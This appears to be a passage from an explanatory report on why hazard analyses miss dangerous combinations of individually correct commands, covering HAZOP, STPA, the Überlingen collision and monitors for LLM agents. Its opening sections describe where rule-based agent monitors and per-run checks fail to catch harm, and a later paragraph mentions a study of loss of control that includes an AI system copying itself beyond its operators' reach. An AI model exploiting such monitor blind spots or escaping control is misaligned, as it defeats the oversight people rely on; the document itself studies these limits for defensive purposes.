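A check can catch a harmful sequence if it has a rule that covers it. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the agent's tool calls in order and blocks the first one that breaks a rule. With a rule such as "no outside email after reading a confidential file", the monitor would block the email even though the same email would be allowed on its own. Chen and Motet's rule for the reactor, that water must follow every addition of catalyst, works in much the same way.

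Checking agents' actions against rules finds only the kinds of harm that someone has already thought of. Every violation in SAFETYDRIFT matches one of two rules about sensitive data leaving through the network, so the study could not have found any other harmful combination. SABER's language model could in principle detect harm that nobody had listed, but the researchers still built a known hazard into every task. Neither study estimates how often agents produce combinations that no one expected.

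For some rules, even a complete log of a run is not enough to tell whether the agent broke them. Suppose an agent may use an employee's medical record to arrange sick leave but not to decide on a promotion. The log shows that the agent read the record and later recommended against promoting the employee, possibly for legitimate reasons. To find out whether the record influenced the recommendation, somebody would have to repeat the run with a different medical record and everything else unchanged. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) proves that a monitor cannot detect violations of this kind if it examines one run at a time and never flags a run that follows the rules.

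### Damage that the log leaves out

In SABER, most of the harm was visible as soon as the run ended, because files were missing or permissions had changed. In a plant, the log may show the commands but not the damage. A complete record of Sayano-Shushenskaya's load commands would not have shown the cracks in the studs. At Longford, the instruments recorded flows and levels but not the temperature of the steel that broke. A judge with just those records could have found the dangerous sequence only by calculating its effect on the metal.

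SABER also started every run in a fresh workspace. This makes the runs comparable, but it excludes harm that builds up from one task to the next, much as the simulated plants excluded wear.

The monitor in SAFETYDRIFT stores only the highest sensitivity level reached so far, so reading 200 sensitive files counts the same as reading one. A record of this kind for the bolt that lost 1/200 of its fatigue life at each start would still show 1/200 after the 200th start, when the bolt had reached the end of its expected life.

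## Why hazard reviews miss combinations, and what has been tried instead

Engineers in industrial plants use hazard analysis to find the rules that commands must follow. Their most common method examines one departure from normal operation at a time, and a widely used design rule lets them ignore pairs of unrelated failures. Both practices have good reasons, but those reasons don't apply when a hidden state links commands that are each correct.

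### HAZOP takes one deviation at a time

In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team of engineers and operators goes through a plant's drawings section by section. They combine a quantity, such as flow or temperature, with a guide word, such as "no", "more", "less" or "reverse", to describe a deviation such as "no flow". For each deviation, they work out what could cause it, what would follow from it, and which safeguards would prevent harm. ICI, where Kletz worked, developed the method in the 1960s.

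Reviewing deviations one by one lets a team cover a whole plant in a reasonable time and work out the consequences of each while treating the rest of the plant as unchanged. Crowley (2017), in *Practical Implementation of System Safety Approaches and STAMP*, points out that a traditional HAZOP assumes the plant has a steady state and is safe in it.

A HAZOP examines deviations from intended values, so it can miss a hidden state in which the intended value is itself dangerous. Esso never carried out the planned HAZOP at Longford. If it had, the team would very likely have considered "no flow" of warm oil and found that the heat exchanger would become dangerously cold. But the restart that broke the exchanger returned the flow to its intended value, so it was not a deviation. To find that danger, the team would also have had to ask what happens when normal flow resumes. Some teams ask such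 questions about batch plants by going through the operating procedure step by step with extra guide words such as "early" and "late".

A safeguard can also issue the harmful command. Crowley describes a North Sea production complex of four linked platforms, where several components failed in one part of the control system. That part was designed to fail safe, so it shut down the whole complex and cut all but emergency power, as if gas had entered a safe area. The emergency generators, which were already unreliable, did not work, and the shutdown system prevented the main ones from restarting. Restoring power took almost two days, during which the people in the accommodation block had very limited life support, although nobody was hurt.

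### The double-failure rule

API 521, the American Petroleum Institute's standard for pressure relief, does not require engineers to design relief valves for two unrelated causes of excess pressure occurring at the same time. Engineers call such a coincidence "double jeopardy". UDT's *Przeoczone zagrożenie* (2025), an article from Poland's technical inspectorate, cites the 1997 edition of the API's guidance for the idea. It explains that without such a limit, a team could keep combining failures until it reached combinations that no plant could protect against.

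UDT gives the example of a vessel designed for 10 bar and supplied by two sources at 50 and 60 bar. Each source has its own pressure-reducing equipment, which fails fully open about once in ten years. If a failure could go unnoticed for a year, the chance of both failing in the same year would be 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100. That is too high to ignore, so the relief valve would have to handle the flow from both sources.

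Now suppose that an alarm reveals the first failure and operators make the equipment safe within four hours. The second failure then has to happen during those four hours, and either one can come first:

2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 4/8,760 ≈ 0.000009 a year

At about nine in a million, the designer can reasonably size the valve for the larger of the two flows alone.

The calculation works only if the failures are independent and somebody notices the first one. If one controller operates both valves, a single fault can open both. Primatech, a consultancy, says more generally that linked failures can be as likely as single ones. Under API 521, designers should also treat an unnoticed failure as an existing condition of the plant, so a valve that has been stuck for months doesn't count as one of the two failures. UDT complains that many review teams forget these limits and dismiss a scenario as soon as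 someone calls it double jeopardy.

### Why correct commands fall outside both reasons

The double-failure rule depends on failures being rare and quickly repaired. Commands are frequent, and a command that is working has no fault to repair. Suppose two optimisers each keep a particular change in force 10 per cent of the time. If the changes are unrelated, they overlap 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If both optimisers respond to the same electricity price, the changes could overlap for up to 876 hours a year. In Spain, grid operators connected lines and cut exports in response to the same oscillation, so those commands were bound to coincide.

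The clause about unnoticed failures helps reviewers account for some hidden states. A review team that knew about the cracked studs at Sayano-Shushenskaya could have treated them as an existing condition and asked what each load command would do to them. The clause is less useful for cold steel or a half-worn bolt, because neither has failed.

Sometimes an accident happens even though no part of the system has failed. Crowley describes an incident on Global Producer III, a tanker that its owners had converted into a stationary oil production vessel. The tanks released gas through a vent that had been well placed for a moving ship. On an unusually still day, gas heavier than air reached the production deck and ignited. A moving tanker would have left the gas behind, and on most days the wind would have carried it away.

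### How many combinations there are

The main practical argument against reviewing commands in combination is the number of combinations. Twenty commands make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. A team that spends ten minutes on each would need a little over three hours for the single commands, about 32 hours for the pairs and 190 hours for the sets of three.

Those figures ignore the order and timing of the commands. Each pair can occur in two orders and each set of three in six, which raises the number of three-command sequences to 6,840 and the time to review them to 1,140 hours. The team would also have to consider different delays between the commands and different states of the plant.

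Research on software suggests that most failures don't need large combinations of conditions. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Richard Kuhn of NIST, the American standards institute, and his colleagues Dolores Wallace and Albert Gallo went through records of software failures and counted how many conditions had to coincide to trigger each one. For instance, a crash that happens only when a file is empty and the printer is offline needs two.

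| Software | One condition | Up to two | Up to three | Up to four | Up to six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 100% |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 100% |

Testing one condition at a time would therefore have missed between about a third and 70 per cent of these failures, but none required a combination of more than six conditions.

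One test can cover many pairs of commands at once. Twenty commands that are each either on or off form 190 pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations of settings, which makes 760 combinations in total. Each test sets all 20 commands and so covers 190 combinations, and eight well-chosen tests are enough to cover all 760. Engineers wouldn't run these tests on a working chemical plant, but they could run them on a digital twin.

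The percentages may not carry over to physical plants. A tester can restart a program from the same state, whereas a plant keeps the effects of earlier commands. The bolt in the earlier example fails only after 200 starts, so no test of two or three starts would reveal the problem. The count also depends on what an investigator treats as a condition. The fracture at Longford needed three conditions, which were cold steel, uneven heating and a weld defect, but the steel became cold only after a much longer chain of events. The software records include only failures that happened and that somebody understood, so they probably underrepresent those that need many rare conditions.

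The testing method adapts better to hidden states. Engineers could add these states to the list of settings, for example by running some tests with the steel cold and others with it warm. They would still have to know which ones to include.

### STPA and its four kinds of unsafe command

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is the method of hazard analysis that Leveson based on her theory that accidents come from missing constraints. It starts from the commands in a system instead of from broken parts. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, a set of course slides, applies it to a reactor with the same catalyst and cooling water as the one in the 1981 accident:

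1. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, such as people dying from exposure to toxic chemicals, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a release of those chemicals.
2. The analyst draws the control structure, which shows who commands what and what information comes back. In the reactor, the operator starts and stops the process, and the computer opens and closes the valves.
3. The analyst takes each command and looks for ways in which it could be unsafe.
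4. The analyst looks for causes of each unsafe command, such as a wrong process model, a delayed measurement or a conflicting command from another controller.

In the third step, STPA has four kinds of unsafe command.

| Kind | Example from the reactor |
|---|---|
| A necessary command is missing | The computer does not open the water valve when the catalyst valve is open |
| A command is harmful | The computer opens the catalyst valve when the water valve is not open |
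| A command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The computer opens the water valve more than X seconds after the catalyst valve |
| A command stops too soon or lasts too long | The computer stops opening the water valve before it is fully open |

The last example is closest to the 1981 accident, in which the water kept flowing too slowly. An analyst who reached that row would ask why the computer might stop too soon, and could find the rule that froze every setting after an alarm. The analyst turns each row into a constraint, such as "the computer must open the water valve within X seconds of the catalyst valve".

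The table lists commands one at a time, but the description of a command's circumstances can mention another command. For example, "Opens the catalyst valve when the water valve is not open" involves two commands. Such a pair appears only if the analyst thinks of it. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) made this step more systematic. The analyst lists the conditions in the controller's process model and checks the command against every combination of their values. Five true-or-false conditions give 32 combinations for each command.

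A hidden state is easy to leave out of such a list. The bracket's two optimisers could pass this analysis if neither optimiser's list included the other's setting.

### Kopeikin's unsafe combinations

Andrew Kopeikin, then at MIT, extended STPA to cases where several controllers share a process. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) replaces the list of single commands with a table of combinations. If two controllers have two commands each, and each command is either given or not, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. The analyst decides when each one would be dangerous. A second table, with eight rows, covers timing, such as one controller starting its command before the other ends its own.

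The tables grow quickly. Three controllers with three commands each would have 2⁹, or 512, combinations before timing is considered. Kopeikin's doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, describes an algorithm that keeps the number manageable by first grouping controllers and commands at a more abstract level. The analysis then checks for gaps, where no controller gives a necessary command, and for overlaps or mismatches, where several controllers act on the same process.

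### Two ways out of a collision

The collision of two aircraft near Überlingen, in southern Germany, on the night of 1 July 2002 shows what such a table can reveal. A Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were approaching each other at right angles, both at 36,000 feet. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators (BFU), describes how one controller at the Zurich control centre was handling both aircraft at one workstation and a delayed Airbus at another. Technicians had disabled the visual conflict alert and, until less than a minute before the collision, the direct telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe who had received an alert tried eleven times to call Zurich.

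Both aircraft also had TCAS, an automatic system that detects nearby aircraft and tells the crew how to avoid them. The TCAS units on two aircraft coordinate, so if one tells its crew to descend, the other tells its crew to climb.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev's crew begins to descend; TCAS tells it to climb and the Boeing to descend |
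| 21:34:58 | The Boeing's crew begins to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. According to BFU's report, the controller's order would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. MiGFlug's blog article *Überlingen* quotes the same report as concluding that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS. However, the Tupolev crew followed the controller, while the Boeing crew followed TCAS.

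Kopeikin and colleagues' table fits this accident, although they do not analyse it. The two commands are "Tupolev, descend" and "Boeing, descend", and each can come from the controller or TCAS. This example assumes that a crew descends if either source tells it to. It also assumes that neither source would tell both aircraft to descend, which leaves nine combinations.

| | TCAS gives no order to descend | TCAS sends the Tupolev down | TCAS sends the Boeing down |
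|---|---|---|---|
| **Controller gives no order to descend** | Collision | Safe | Safe |
| **Controller sends the Tupolev down** | Safe | Safe | Collision |
| **Controller sends the Boeing down** | Safe | Collision | Safe |

An analyst who tested each source alone would see only the first row and the first column, where every order to descend prevents the collision. The two other collisions appear only when the analyst considers both sources together.

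The hidden state was the order the other source had given. TCAS had no information about the controller's order, and the controller could learn of a TCAS instruction only if a pilot reported it by radio. The Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after receiving it, because the pilot in command was briefly alone at the controls and then the frequency was busy. Even if the controller had heard the report, BFU doubts that he could have prevented the collision in the remaining 13 seconds.

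BFU did not consider every command correct. It listed the controller's order among the immediate causes because it came too late to keep the aircraft at the required distance. It also listed the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending against the TCAS instruction. The crew's rules were contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual described air traffic control as having the highest priority in avoiding collisions, but the rules also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction. BFU considered the Boeing crew's reaction correct.

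The remedy was a rule that pilots should follow TCAS even when a controller says otherwise. Japanese investigators, who were already working on a 2001 near-collision between two Japan Airlines aircraft, asked for this change eleven days after Überlingen. BFU recommended it in October 2002, and the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its rules in November 2003, as MiGFlug recounts. Like the selectors in the dairy barn, the rule works only for a conflict that somebody has identified.

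### How STPA compares with older methods

Some older methods do examine combinations. Bell Laboratories invented fault trees in 1961 to find sets of failures that could launch a Minuteman missile by accident. An analyst starts with the accident and works backwards, noting which failures could cause it alone and which would have to occur together. Thomas objects mainly that fault trees combine failures, whereas in many modern accidents no component failed. Analysts also usually assume that the failures are independent, and they have no systematic way to find the causes in the first place.

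One of Thomas's examples, a fault tree for an aircraft collision avoidance system, omits the possibility that a conflict alert appears and the controller does not notice it. At Überlingen, an audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision and nobody in the control room heard it, although the BFU thinks it would have been of little use by then.

The evidence that STPA finds more than older methods is encouraging but limited. Leveson reports in the introduction to the *STPA Handbook* that in comparisons, STPA found all the scenarios the older methods found and many others, at lower cost. Kopeikin's version of STPA also found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system, a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, had missed. But Leveson developed STPA and supervised Kopeikin's thesis, and a second analysis of any system is likely to find something new.

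Studies by other researchers have had more mixed results. Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner (2015) had 21 students apply STPA, fault trees, and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts consider how each component could fail. STPA produced a wider range of software safety requirements but took inexperienced analysts longer. Sulaman and colleagues (2019) applied STPA and FMEA to a car's collision avoidance system and got similar results from both. Neither study tested whether analysts using these methods find harmful combinations of correct commands, so both are only indirect evidence on that question.

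Scale is a problem for STPA too. With 20 commands and five true-or-false conditions, Thomas's procedure gives 640 rows to check, and with ten conditions it gives 20,480. Software can generate the rows and apply general rules to many of them, but somebody has to write those rules.

The results of STPA also depend on who does the analysis. In 2012, Thomas described existing applications of the method as "ad-hoc". He was still working on its final step, the search for causes, in *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2023). His goals included making the results depend less on the analyst, helping beginners who get stuck, and giving reviewers a way to find gaps. HAZOP results depend on the team too, so this is a reason to review the results of either method rather than to prefer one.

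STPA is also limited because it produces no numbers. Harkleroad (2013), in a review at MIT Lincoln Laboratory for the American aviation regulator, describes it as a qualitative method that applies mainly to early system design. For the bracket, an analyst could use STPA to find that raising the pressure is unsafe when the vessel fills too often, but would still need a fatigue calculation to find that 80 fillings a day is too often. At Anacortes, the method's list of causes would have prompted an analyst to ask whether the process model was wrong. The analyst might then have noticed that temperature measurements were missing, but it is less clear that they would have doubted a damage curve that the whole industry used.

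### Rules for AI in plants

In December 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies give operators of critical infrastructure four principles: understand AI and its risks, consider whether it suits the task, establish governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. They also advise against letting language models make safety decisions.

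This advice would rule out some dangerous designs, but it is voluntary and does not require operators to check commands together. An operator could follow all four principles and still test each command with the others left unchanged. Human oversight would not necessarily catch a dangerous combination, since the people who approved the restart at Longford did not know about the danger.

Guidance on AI in functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective equipment acting correctly, is also still advisory. In 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, that sorts uses of AI by how directly safety depends on them and by how well existing methods can verify the technology. A technical report contains no requirements, so it cannot make a joint check compulsory. ISO and IEC have been developing a fuller specification, ISO/IEC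 TS 22440.

Researchers have begun to apply STPA to AI systems themselves. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses it to help people responsible for systems that contain AI identify how they might lose control of those systems. It considers possibilities ranging from an AI system copying itself out of its operators' reach to a gradual loss of human influence. It is a research framework and does not bind plant operators.

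An operator who wants a joint check therefore has to write it into the plant's own rules. If the plant has several AI agents, the rules could require each agent to submit its proposed commands to one shared gate, which would test them together with every command already in force. Kopeikin's tables could help engineers decide which combinations the gate should reject.
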